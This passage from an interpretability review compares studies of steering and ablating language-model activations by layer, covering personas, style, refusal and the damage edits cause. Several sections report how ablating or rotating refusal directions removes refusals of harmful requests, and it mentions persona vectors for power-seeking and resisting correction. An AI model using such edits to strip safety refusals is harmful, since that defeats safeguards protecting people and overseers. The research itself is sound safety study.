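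Speakers also shared fewer features in deeper layers. The Assistant and all four personas had 24 of the 108 features in common at layer 9 (22%), 20 of 225 at layer 17 (9%) and 9 of 196 at layer 22 (5%). In Llama 3.1 8B, the shared portion fell from 16% at layer 7 to 2% at layer 23.

Features that bring out the Assistant were active in all three settings only at layer 9. Stories accounted for 27% of their average activation there and 0% at the later layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that early layers represent the Assistant in every setting, because one of the eight features at layer 9 fires almost only on story requests. Among the features for the Assistant's traits and identity, only one was active in more than about 2% of stories. In Llama, trait and identity features were almost absent from stories at every layer tested. Both models show these features in roleplay, so that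 finding is better supported.

### Removing an early persona feature

If speakers share their early features, removing one of those features should affect several speakers. Editing layer 9 to stop a model from playing a malicious character might also change the Assistant. The same edit at layer 22 would be more likely to affect only one character or subject.

This prediction is based on steering, and removal may work differently. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They suggest that the autoencoder splits one representation among several features, and that the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Removing one early feature might do little, but removing a whole group could change every speaker.

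The study gives only indirect evidence on whether speaker features overlap with basic language processing. At layer 9, steering along 32% of the features changed paragraphing, punctuation or grammar, compared with 19% of the random directions that had a consistent effect. The figures were 23% and 10% at layer 17, and 26% and 5% at layer 22. Speaker features therefore seem somewhat tied to the form of the text, but no more so at layer 9 than at the later layers. The random samples contained only 20 to 36 directions per layer, and Danilov and colleagues did not measure how well the model wrote after a feature was removed.

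Two features at layer 9 in Gemma are important to personas. They were active in under 8% of Assistant conversations but in nearly all story requests and most roleplay. Reducing them made the model sound like an Assistant describing a character, while increasing them made it speak as the character, a state Danilov and colleagues call immersive simulation mode. In Llama, the clearest equivalent was at layer 15 of 32, so features with this effect may be early in one model and in the middle of another.

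### Other evidence on the depth of personas

Most other studies also place personas in the middle of the model or later. *DPN-LE* (2026) plotted MLP activations for opposite personality traits and found that they formed separate clusters from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found most persona neurons in the middle layers. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to recover personality a little earlier, with most of the improvement between about layers 5 and 12.

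Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Personality Vector* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for a personality diverge increasingly from the original with depth, and interprets this as evidence that deeper layers encode traits. But small differences from each layer accumulate in the residual stream, so divergence could grow with depth even if every layer contributed equally. Studies that steer only the middle layers provide no evidence about steering at other layers. *Persona Matters* fixed its edits at about half depth because earlier work had recommended it, and Subbiah and colleagues tried only layers 16 and 20.

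*The Geometry of Persona* (2025) makes the most direct claim about early layers. Its best edits were at layers 14 to 16, and it states that adding a personality at layers 0 to 10 disrupts the model's basic language abilities. A search for the layer that best controls personality cannot establish this on its own, because an early edit may simply have no effect on the trait. Testing the claim requires separately measuring grammar or fluency after edits at each layer.

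The best layer may also change as the model writes. Wicaksana and colleagues tracked how closely the activations of Llama 3.1 8B aligned with two persona vectors, one for power-seeking and one for resisting correction. In an example reply, the layers most aligned with each persona changed, and for one persona they shifted from deeper layers to earlier ones. Alignment alone does not show that the model uses these directions.

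### Recognising a style

A model has to recognise casual style when it reads and produce it when it writes casually. Recognition can begin in the early layers because many signs of style are single words.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", while the other was more direct. The direct versions drew more formal replies. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe could detect the difference from layer 1 and did best at layer 5. Swapping activations between the versions changed the output most at layers 0 to 7, roughly the first quarter of the model.

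*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) found a similar pattern for sentiment. Swapping the activations of positive and negative words had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3 of 12, peaking at layer 0. These tests are causal, but their design favours early layers. Near the input, a token's activation is still close to its embedding, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the word in the prompt. Any property carried by individual words should therefore show a large effect there.

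Recognising emotion needs more context. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes for emotion performed at chance at layer 0, but a quarter of the way through the model their accuracy exceeded 60% in Qwen3 4B and 70% in Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy peaked three quarters of the way through Qwen3 and halfway through Llama. An early feature that seems to track sentiment may represent something else. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with a sentiment probe came from layer 0 and was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably represented the language of reviewing. By contrast, a small set of early features for individual words largely explained the toxicity probe at every layer.

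### Producing a style

In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared where style can be detected in Llama 2 7B Chat with where steering can change it. They made a style vector for each user by subtracting activations on generic replies from activations on the user's own writing. Probes could separate the two kinds of text at every layer, with a ranking score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Steering worked best from about layer 15 of 32 onward. Early layers therefore contained style information that was of little use for changing the output, as Foo and Lee found for refusal at layer 8.

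The measures used limit what this result shows about style. A user's real text differs from a generic reply in opinions and facts as well as style, so a probe could succeed without recognising style. Zhang and colleagues judged steering by how many words the output shared with the user's actual text, and the gains varied widely. On one measure of this overlap, the score rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts.

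Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, controlled for vocabulary much better by comparing slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "That movie was straight fire" and "a big fire in London", in English, Hebrew and Russian. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B that were more active on the slang uses, at layers 9 and 20 of 42. The signal was spread across more features at layer 9, where 892 were active on at least 5% of slang tokens, compared with 169 at layer 20. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 ranked among the hundred most slang-related in all three languages. These shared features were more alike at layer 20, where their average cosine similarity was 0.152, up from 0.065 at layer 9.

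Steering along the shared features made new text more or less formal. At layer 20, the correlation between steering strength and formality was between −0.40 and −0.51 in the three languages, and the effect also appeared in six other languages, including Japanese and Amharic. At layer 9, 21% of the way through the model, the correlations were somewhat stronger. This is the best evidence that an early edit can control how a model writes, and it conflicts with the idea that models begin to produce style only in their middle layers.

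The comparison between the layers is less certain. A vector of fixed length makes a larger relative change where the residual stream is shorter, which could account for the stronger effect at layer 9. The judge's formality scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.62. Adding informality at layer 9 shows that later layers respond to the direction, but an ablation would be needed to test whether casual writing normally depends on it there.

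Other evidence on production is mostly correlational. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025) used probes on the prompt's activations to predict the style of the coming translation, with accuracy peaking at about 95% in the intermediate layers. But the prompts contained examples in the desired style, so the probes could have been recognising those. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that directions for expressed emotion became consistent in later layers, with cosines typically above 0.90, much like persona directions after their turn. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that early layers hardly distinguish literary styles, but this claim has little support because the neurons it analysed were all in layers 16 to 23.

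### Comparison with refusal

The depth at which researchers can read a behaviour is often well before the depth at which editing it works best.

| Behaviour | Reading it from activations | Changing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Near-perfect by layer 8 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Ablation peaks at layer 17 and does almost nothing at layer 8 |
| Persona | Opposite traits separate from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B | Steering works best at the attention block of layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B |
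| Style of the prompt | From layer 1 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B | Swapping activations has most effect in layers 0 to 7 |
| Style of the reply | At every layer in Llama 2 7B Chat | Steering works best from about layer 15 of 32, but also works at layer 9 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B |

Models recognise style in a prompt in their early layers, at least when single words reveal it. Refusal of harmful requests does not seem to depend on early layers in the same way, since single-layer ablations in the first third of the network had little effect in every model tested. Personas are mostly not determined early either, although Gemma 3 4B has features at layer 9 that help determine whether it speaks as a character. Whether early layers control the style a model writes in is unsettled, because the evidence that they do comes from one model and two layers.

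Researchers have ablated refusal directions at early, middle and late layers and compared the results. For persona and style, most of the causal evidence comes from adding a direction instead. The clearest removal experiment, on the attention heads Izawa and colleagues studied, left out the early layers. None of these studies removed an early persona or style direction and then tested the model's grammar.

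Refusal and persona reach their strongest effects at similar depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona direction turns at layer 14, and the harm direction that Mohammad and Bayazıt studied usually strengthens fastest between layers 14 and 18. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) also found some overlap between persona and refusal directions, which similar depth alone would not imply. In one of its models, steering toward conscientiousness moved activations away from the refusal direction, and neuroticism was the only personality trait aligned with it. Making that model more conscientious could therefore also make it less likely to refuse.

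## How the damage from an edit depends on its layer

Edits to early layers usually change refusal and persona very little, but they could still damage grammar, arithmetic or knowledge. Most studies that compare layers measure only how well the edit works, and much of the evidence on damage is therefore indirect.

### How an edit travels

Let δ be the change an edit makes to a token's activation h, and let B(h) be everything the next layer's attention and MLP blocks add to it. After that layer, the change is:

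δ′ = δ + B(h + δ) − B(h)

An early edit can shrink or grow much more than a late one because more layers respond to it. The original change stays in the residual stream, and each later layer adds its response. Suppose each response is a tenth as long as the change that reaches that layer. If the responses point the opposite way to the change, 12% of it is left after 20 layers (0.9²⁰) and 73% after three. If they point the same way, the change grows to 6.7 times its original size after 20 layers (1.1²⁰) and 1.3 times after three.

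Attention also carries the change to later tokens. The edit can alter both what attention copies and how strongly tokens attend to one another. The change can also spread through the generated text. If an edit changes which word the model chooses, the model processes that word from the first layer up when it predicts the next one, so even an edit at the last layer can derail a long reply.

Layer normalisation rescales the activation before each block processes it. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation therefore shrinks the original activation by about 11% after rescaling, and adding one twice as long shrinks it by about 55%. An edit's length relative to the activation matters more than its absolute length. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5 7B the length of the residual stream grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and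 rises sharply near the output. This difference in length alone could make a vector of fixed length do more damage in the first few layers than in the middle.

Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. Ablating a direction r at the start of layer l sets the activation's component along r to zero, but the remaining blocks can write along r again. At the output, the component is the sum of what those attention and MLP blocks (a_k and m_k) have written:

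r·h_final = Σ r·(a_k + m_k), summed over all layers k from l onward

An ablation at layer 5 will leave most of the refusal signal intact if the blocks that write most of it come after that layer, even if no block reacts to the edit. Self-repair is the stronger claim that later blocks write more along r after the edit than they would have without it. Researchers can test for it by comparing each block's contribution with and without the edit.

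### Editing every layer

If an edit adds a direction r, scaled by α, at each of 32 layers, it adds 32αr to the residual stream in total, before counting the blocks' responses. Ablating r at every layer does not build up in this way, because after the first layer each ablation removes only what the blocks have written along r since the previous ablation.

Dang and Ngo compared the two kinds of edit in eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using a refusal direction and 100-question versions of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks for four of the models.

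| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, added | GSM8K, ablated | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, added | MMLU, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 64 | 86 | 66 | 51 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 0 | 82 | 61 | 0 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 81 | 92 | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 0 | 94 | 71 | 0 | 70 |

Guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a score of 0 means the model no longer gave usable answers. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be noise. In six of the eight models, the scores for addition are identical to those for one of the rotation methods, so the two edits may have been the same in practice.

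The ablation covered the early layers as well as the others, and scores stayed close to those of the unedited models. This suggests the early layers don't depend heavily on this direction for the abilities tested. It is weaker evidence about the early layers' own directions, because Dang and Ngo used one direction per model, chosen for its similarity to the directions at all other layers.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer in models that accept images as well as text. They used refusal directions computed from text to make the models refuse harmful images. Their method selects a layer partly by how well its direction separates safe from unsafe text. They measured the effect on ordinary abilities with MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic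 subjects.

| Model | Unedited | One selected layer | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.5% | 26.6% | 17.4% |
| Molmo2 8B | 34.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 36.5% | 36.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 39.3% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.6% | 24.5% | 18.1% |

Steering every layer severely damaged four of the five models, and in some it also defeated the purpose of the edit. Refusal of harmful images fell from 43% to under 1% in Gemma 3 and from 68% to under 1% in Molmo2. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so garbled replies may explain part of the drop.

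This comparison can't show that the early layers caused the damage, because editing all layers instead of one changes the number of edits and their total size as well as their depth. Qwen3.5 also lost 11 points when steered only at layer 22, a drop D'Incà and colleagues attribute to the model refusing too often.

### Comparing early, middle and late edits

In another experiment, Dang and Ngo applied the same rotation to different sets of layers in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The rotation turned activations within a plane containing the refusal direction and kept their length unchanged. The sets were the first half of the layers (a broader definition of "early" than the usual first third), the second half, a random half, all layers, and layers selected because harmful and harmless prompts fell on opposite sides of zero along the direction.

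Editing the first half of the layers, or a random half, left at least 97% of refusals in place. Editing the second half left 94% to 95% in the Qwen models and 69% in Gemma. Yet editing all layers, or only the selected ones, removed almost all refusals, so the effects of editing the two halves do not simply add up. One possible reason is that blocks in the second half write the refusal signal again after an edit to the first half, while an edit to the second half comes after some blocks have already used the signal. Dang and Ngo also chose the rotation strength that worked best for the selected layers, which favoured those layers in the comparison.

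Dang and Ngo write that steering early layers disrupts unrelated representations, but they give no fluency scores for edits to the first half of the layers alone. They did find damage when they edited all layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B. One safety classifier flagged 98% of the replies as unsafe, while another flagged only 31%. When they read the replies, they found that the first classifier was flagging broken text.

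The paper's main experiments include direct measures of text quality, but they don't isolate the effect of layer choice. In Gemma 2 2B, 82% of four-word sequences were repeats when a standard rotation method edited all layers, compared with 2% when the paper's own method edited selected layers. The standard method also changes the length of the activation, which could account for some of the difference.

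He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steered Gemma 2 2B toward refusal at each layer separately and found that this worked best at about layers 8 to 13 of 26. The unedited model already refused 94% of the harmful prompts, so there was little room for improvement. They measured only refusal in this layer comparison, not damage to the model's other abilities.

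He and colleagues measured text quality only at layer 10. The unedited model made 0.87 grammatical errors per hundred tokens. The rate rose to 1.26 with a vector from a single pair of prompts and 1.18 with one averaged over many pairs, but only to 0.95 when they edited selected sparse-autoencoder features. Much of the damage at this layer therefore came from how they made the edit, although they tuned the strength of each method separately.

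Edits at later layers can also be harmful. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained small networks to move activations typical of unsafe replies toward those of safe ones, and chose a layer for each model at about half depth or later. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the edit cut MMLU from 57.6% to 43.2% but left GSM8K unchanged at 61.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU rose slightly. Guan and colleagues also tested a wider range of layers, but for those edits they measured safety and excessive refusal, not general ability. In Llama, editing layer 8 of 32 initially looked better than editing layer 16, but its safety benefit held up much worse after fine-tuning on harmless data.

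When D'Incà and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B at layer 10 of 34 with an early version of their method, the model refused 96% of safe images. Steering at an early layer can therefore have a strong effect on behaviour, though here it was indiscriminate. This result doesn't show whether the model's other abilities suffered.

### When the middle layer has no effect

The best layer also depends on what the edit is meant to change. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicted the best layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top token at that layer, such as "7" for "2 + 5 =".

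In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this share was zero through layer 15 for all five kinds of question tested, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering toward a particular answer worked best at layers 22 to 24, and for four of the five kinds the measure identified the best layer or one almost as good. Across layers, the measure's correlation with the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87. Both increase with depth, which explains part of the correlation, but the pooled correlation was still 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth.

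Billa then tried to replace "London" with "Paris" in the models' answers. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, left the text unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B, steering worked at layer 13 of 16 and had no effect at layer 8.

Billa's explanation is that the output step is approximately linear. Writing C for that step, adding a vector d to the activation gives:

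C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering should then work if C(d) favours the desired token. This formula covers only the part of the edit that reaches the output unchanged, and leaves out how the blocks in between respond to the edit. The approximation is reasonable for an edit two or three layers from the end, but poor for an edit that passes through twenty layers.

Refusal depends more on these intermediate steps, so the middle layer's failure to change a fact does not contradict the results for behaviour. In Billa's test on Llama 3.2 1B, steering refusal worked from layer 8 of 16 onward. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 0 did not change the text, but this is weak evidence that early edits are safe. Billa scaled the edit to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at that layer, and that difference is probably small so early in the model.

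Billa also measured collateral damage, using the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, steering at layer 23 raised the probability of the target answer by 0.239, and the ratio of this gain to the KL divergence was 0.837. At layer 13, the gain was 0.006 and the ratio 0.094. The divergence was therefore about 0.29 at layer 23 and 0.06 at layer 13. The middle-layer edit did about a fifth as much damage as the edit at layer 23, but raised the probability of the target answer by only a fortieth as much.

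An edit at a poorly chosen layer can look harmless at one strength and harmful at another. Strengthening it until it works as well as an edit at a better layer may do much more damage. Across 27 concepts in Gemma, the length of the added vector correlated at 0.96 with the KL divergence, so researchers need to state whether they compare layers at equal vector length or at equal effect.

### Three explanations of early damage

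An early edit might make a model's writing worse for at least three reasons. The direction may overlap with features that the early layers use to process words and grammar. Researchers may have estimated the direction badly, so that it reflects chance differences between their prompts. Or an early edit in any direction may do more harm because errors have more layers in which to grow.

A badly estimated direction can be much more harmful than a random one, because chance differences between two sets of prompts tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose one direction accounts for half the variance and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 4,095 dimensions. Ablating a random direction would remove about 0.02% of the variance on average, while ablating a difference-in-means direction that was pure noise would remove about 17%. The edit could then damage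 the model's ability to produce ordinary text, even if the behaviour were unrelated to that ability.

The explanations predict different results for a set of controls. The first three rows of the table cover edits of equal size at the same early layer.

| Control | If features are shared | If the estimate is poor | If errors grow over more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a random direction | Less damage | Unclear | Similar damage |
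| Shuffle the prompts' labels before computing the direction | Less damage | Similar damage | Similar damage |
| Compute the direction from many more prompts | Similar damage | Less damage | Similar damage |
| Move a random edit of the same relative size to a later layer | Similar damage | Similar damage | Less damage |

Shuffling the labels means assigning prompts to the "harmful" and "harmless" sets at random. The resulting direction reflects the usual sampling noise but no consistent difference in harm, vocabulary or style. More than one explanation can be true, so a single control is unlikely to show which ones are.

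Billa came closest to testing whether errors grow more from early layers, by adding small random vectors at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and measuring the change in the output scores:

λ = average of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α

Here f is the rest of the model, ε is a random direction of length one, and α is 1% of the activation's length. For arithmetic prompts, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 583 at layer 23. This doesn't necessarily mean that earlier layers are more sensitive, because λ is the change in output per unit of length and so depends on the length of the residual stream. If the stream were about 1.8 times as long at layer 23 as at layer 18, the same relative edit would change the output equally at both.

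At layer 25, the last in the model, λ rose to 1,469 even though no blocks remained in which an error could grow, so sensitivity must depend on more than the number of remaining layers. Billa's measure does not show whether a change in the scores would make the text worse, and Billa did not compare the random vectors with a behavioural direction of the same length.

Other experiments with random directions measured behaviour instead of damage. Foo and Lee found that ablating random directions hardly affected refusal at any layer they tested. Adding random vectors can have larger effects. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that at two layers, adding random vectors of the same size as a harm direction had about a third to a half of that direction's effect on refusal.

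Directions estimated in early layers are not always unreliable. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that harm directions at layer 4 were very similar across different samples of prompts. D'Incà and colleagues used this kind of agreement as one criterion for choosing a layer, comparing the directions from two different sets of text prompts. When they dropped the criterion, their method chose another layer in Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Accuracy did not fall in the other four models. The Gemma result suggests that a less reliable direction can do more damage, but D'Incà and colleagues don't state which layer replaced the original, and it may have differed in other ways.

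D'Incà and colleagues also found that steering a single later layer can do as much damage as steering every layer. In Gemma 3, image activations had a large component along the refusal direction whether or not the image was harmful. They normally corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for plain coloured images before deciding how to steer. Without the correction, steering only layer 26 of 34 lowered accuracy to 17.2%, about the same as steering every layer. This fits the earlier calculation that overlap with the mean activation can affect every input.

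The most relevant evidence for shared features is still Kong and colleagues' finding that grammar suffers most when certain neurons in the first layers change, although they did not edit a behavioural direction. *The Geometry of Persona* reports disrupted language after edits to early layers, which could have any of the three causes. A decisive experiment would apply behavioural, random and shuffled-label directions at every layer, at the same relative size, and measure both grammar and the intended behaviour. None of the studies that compared layers did all of this.

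## Whether overlap between directions predicts the damage

If an edit does damage because its direction overlaps with directions the model needs, the damage should grow with the cosine between them. Researchers could then measure the cosine in advance and avoid the most harmful edits. Results from 2026 studies differ on how well this works.

### Safety features and language features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared features for safety with features for language identity, such as "this prompt is in Hindi". They studied every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their prompts came from a set of 7,745 ethically doubtful questions about technology, written in English and translated into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi.

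At each layer, a sparse autoencoder split the activation at the prompt's last token into features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar ranked the features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They called the five that best predicted a harmful reply "harm features" and the five that best predicted a safe reply or a refusal "harmless features". They chose five features for each language in the same way. To measure overlap, they took each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of a language's five features and averaged the results. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this average would be about 0.02.

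In the first third of the layers, the features carried almost no information about whether the reply would be harmful, in any model or language, but safety and language features already overlapped by 0.09 to 0.27. In the last third, the overlap for harm features rose to an average of 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 in Gemma. The safety signal also peaked late for every language in Qwen and Gemma, and for most languages in Llama.

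Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that safety features are tied to language before they play any role in safety. But their method picks five "safety features" at every layer, even where no feature predicts harm. In the early layers, these may be vocabulary or script features that happened to rank highest, and such features could easily lie near language features.

Early layers may still contain information about harm, despite the weak early signal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar read the activations only at the last token, which receives information about the request gradually. Their task was also harder than separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because all the questions were doubtful and they used the features to predict how the model would respond.

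### Ablating harm features

To test whether the overlap matters, Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the five harm features for Hindi in each model, at the layer where the harm signal was strongest, while the model wrote its first 100 tokens. This should make replies safer. Three judge models then rated the replies' fluency.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 26 of 32 | 21 of 28 | 39 of 42 |
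| Overlap of harm and language features | 0.518 | 0.541 | 0.041 |
| Fully fluent replies after the edit | 76.1% | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Harmful replies before and after | 27.2%, 8.2% | 50.9%, 19.6% | 10.9%, 7.5% |

Gemma, the model with little overlap, kept its fluency best and stayed in Hindi, while the other two often drifted out of it. With three models, this is a single contrast between Gemma and the others. Llama and Qwen differ slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction, since Qwen had both the higher overlap and the higher fluency. Upadhyaya and Sikdar give no fluency scores from before the edit, so Gemma may simply have written better Hindi to begin with.

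Gemma's edit also reduced the share of harmful replies by only 3 percentage points, compared with 19 in Llama and 31 in Qwen, so it may have done less damage because it had a weaker effect overall. Gemma had only two layers left after the edit, while Llama had five and Qwen had six. The judges who rated replies for harm had instructions to count incoherent text as safe, so some of the apparent safety gain in Llama and Qwen could come from incoherent replies.

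A second test avoids several of these problems by using only Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the same kind of features on a different set of harmful prompts in four languages.

| Language | Overlap | Fully fluent replies | Fall in share of lines in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 92.6% | 3.9 points |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 88.2% | 10.5 points |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 80.4% | 22.5 points |
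| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 80.0% | 19.5 points |

Fluency fell as overlap rose. The edit cut harmful replies by about 7 points in every language, so its strength does not explain the differences in fluency. The main remaining doubt is that English, which has the lowest overlap, is probably also the language Llama writes best without an edit. Four languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

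The largest effect came from an experiment on Vietnamese prompts in Qwen. At layer 19, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Both sets overlapped strongly with the features for their own language (0.451 and 0.466). Harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, a relative reduction of 20.4%, but the share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points and only 64% of replies were fully fluent. They repeated the experiment with safety features almost perpendicular to the language features (0.029 and 0.038). The share of Vietnamese changed by only about one percentage point, but the relative reduction in harmful replies shrank to 12.4%.

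Upadhyaya and Sikdar describe this as a trade-off between safety and preserving the language. The benefit for language is clear, but it is unclear whether safety suffered. The two edits differed by 1.6 points on safety, or about two dozen replies if the test used all 1,500 prompts, and chance could produce a gap of that size. Replies that the first edit garbled would also have counted as safe. Even if safety did suffer, the reason could be that the perpendicular features predicted harm less well, since restricting the choice of features rules out some of the best ones.

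These experiments are good evidence that removing or adding a direction close to a language feature disturbs that language. They don't show whether the early overlap has consequences, because every edit was in the middle or late layers. They also tested the choice of language and general fluency, rather than the joining of word fragments or grammatical agreement.

### How much the cosine predicts

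Ong and colleagues compared far more pairs of directions. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours near the middle of three models affected the other behaviours in a set of 67. The cosine between two steering directions accounted for 19% of the variation in these side effects in Qwen2.5 7B, 6% in Gemma 3 4B and 1% in Gemma 3 12B. Adjusted versions of the cosine accounted for at most 23%. The best version differed between models, and finding it required the side-effect measurements it was meant to predict.

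Cosine predicts side effects poorly partly because it is the same whichever of two directions is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs.

This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one that later layers read to detect it. Suppose two behaviours have steering directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and reading directions r₁ = (1, −1) and r₂ = (1, 1). Then:

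effect of steering 1 on behaviour 2: r₂·v₁ = 1

effect of steering 2 on behaviour 1: r₁·v₂ = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

Each vector still strengthens its own behaviour, by 1 and 1.4 respectively. But their effects on each other's behaviour have opposite signs, although the cosine is 0.6 in both cases.

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast from two parts. A matrix W, fitted to activations from unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. A probe r_j then reads behaviour j there. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

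M_ij = r_j·(W v_i)

For the top tenth of predicted side effects, this gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It ranked side effects only moderately well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, but it beat the plain cosine (0.14 to 0.28) in all six comparisons.

The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone for 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change under almost any edit. If a basic language ability were this sensitive, many unrelated edits would harm it, and its cosine with any one of them would be a poor predictor of the risk.

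### When the cosine works well

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found a much closer relationship for a single outcome. They steered six models toward traits such as openness and sycophancy, and measured how this changed the models' compliance with harmful requests. The steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the models less safe, and vectors pointing toward it made them safer. Removing the refusal component from the steering vectors reduced their effect on safety, which is evidence that the overlap caused this effect.

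Studying one outcome removes the differences in sensitivity that Ong and colleagues found between behaviours, which could explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Ong and colleagues also looked at refusal separately in Gemma 3 4B and found almost no relationship with the cosine. Model size may matter, since Gemma 3 4B is nearly as small as the one model in which Li and colleagues found no such relationship. The prompts differed too. Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, while Li and colleagues got their clearest results from harmful requests combined with a simple jailbreak. Li and colleagues also calculated their correlations from few vectors, about nine per model judging by the reported significance levels.

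A low cosine between two steering directions doesn't guarantee that the behaviours they control are independent. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) made steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed others. The paper concludes that separate changes to the activations can lead to the same shift in behaviour, which would happen if later layers combined those changes.

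A clear overlap also does not always lead to a large side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated, and steering a model toward nervousness made it more careless, as the correlation predicted. However, the increase in carelessness was only 18% as large as the increase in nervousness.

The cosine also depends on which of many equally good directions a researcher finds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The behaviour hardly changed, with average differences of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. If the original and random vectors are equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. An overlap of 0.4 with some other feature would then typically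 fall to about 0.28, with no visible change in the steering's effect.

### Screening features before an edit

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects for individual features instead of whole behaviours. For a small edit that adds α times a feature's direction d, the change in a later feature j is approximately:

Δu_j ≈ α (g_j·d)

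Here g_j is the gradient of feature j, the direction in which it responds most strongly. Side effects should spread widely if d has a component along many of these gradients. Calculating the gradient of every later feature takes a lot of compute, so Duan tested measures that take less. One of them, crowding, is the average absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

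Duan steered 300 features in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, about halfway through the model or later, and counted how many later features changed noticeably. Crowding was the best single predictor of this count in GPT-2, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output scores, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the feature's encoder weights and how consistent the steering effect was across contexts, which is a different outcome from the count.

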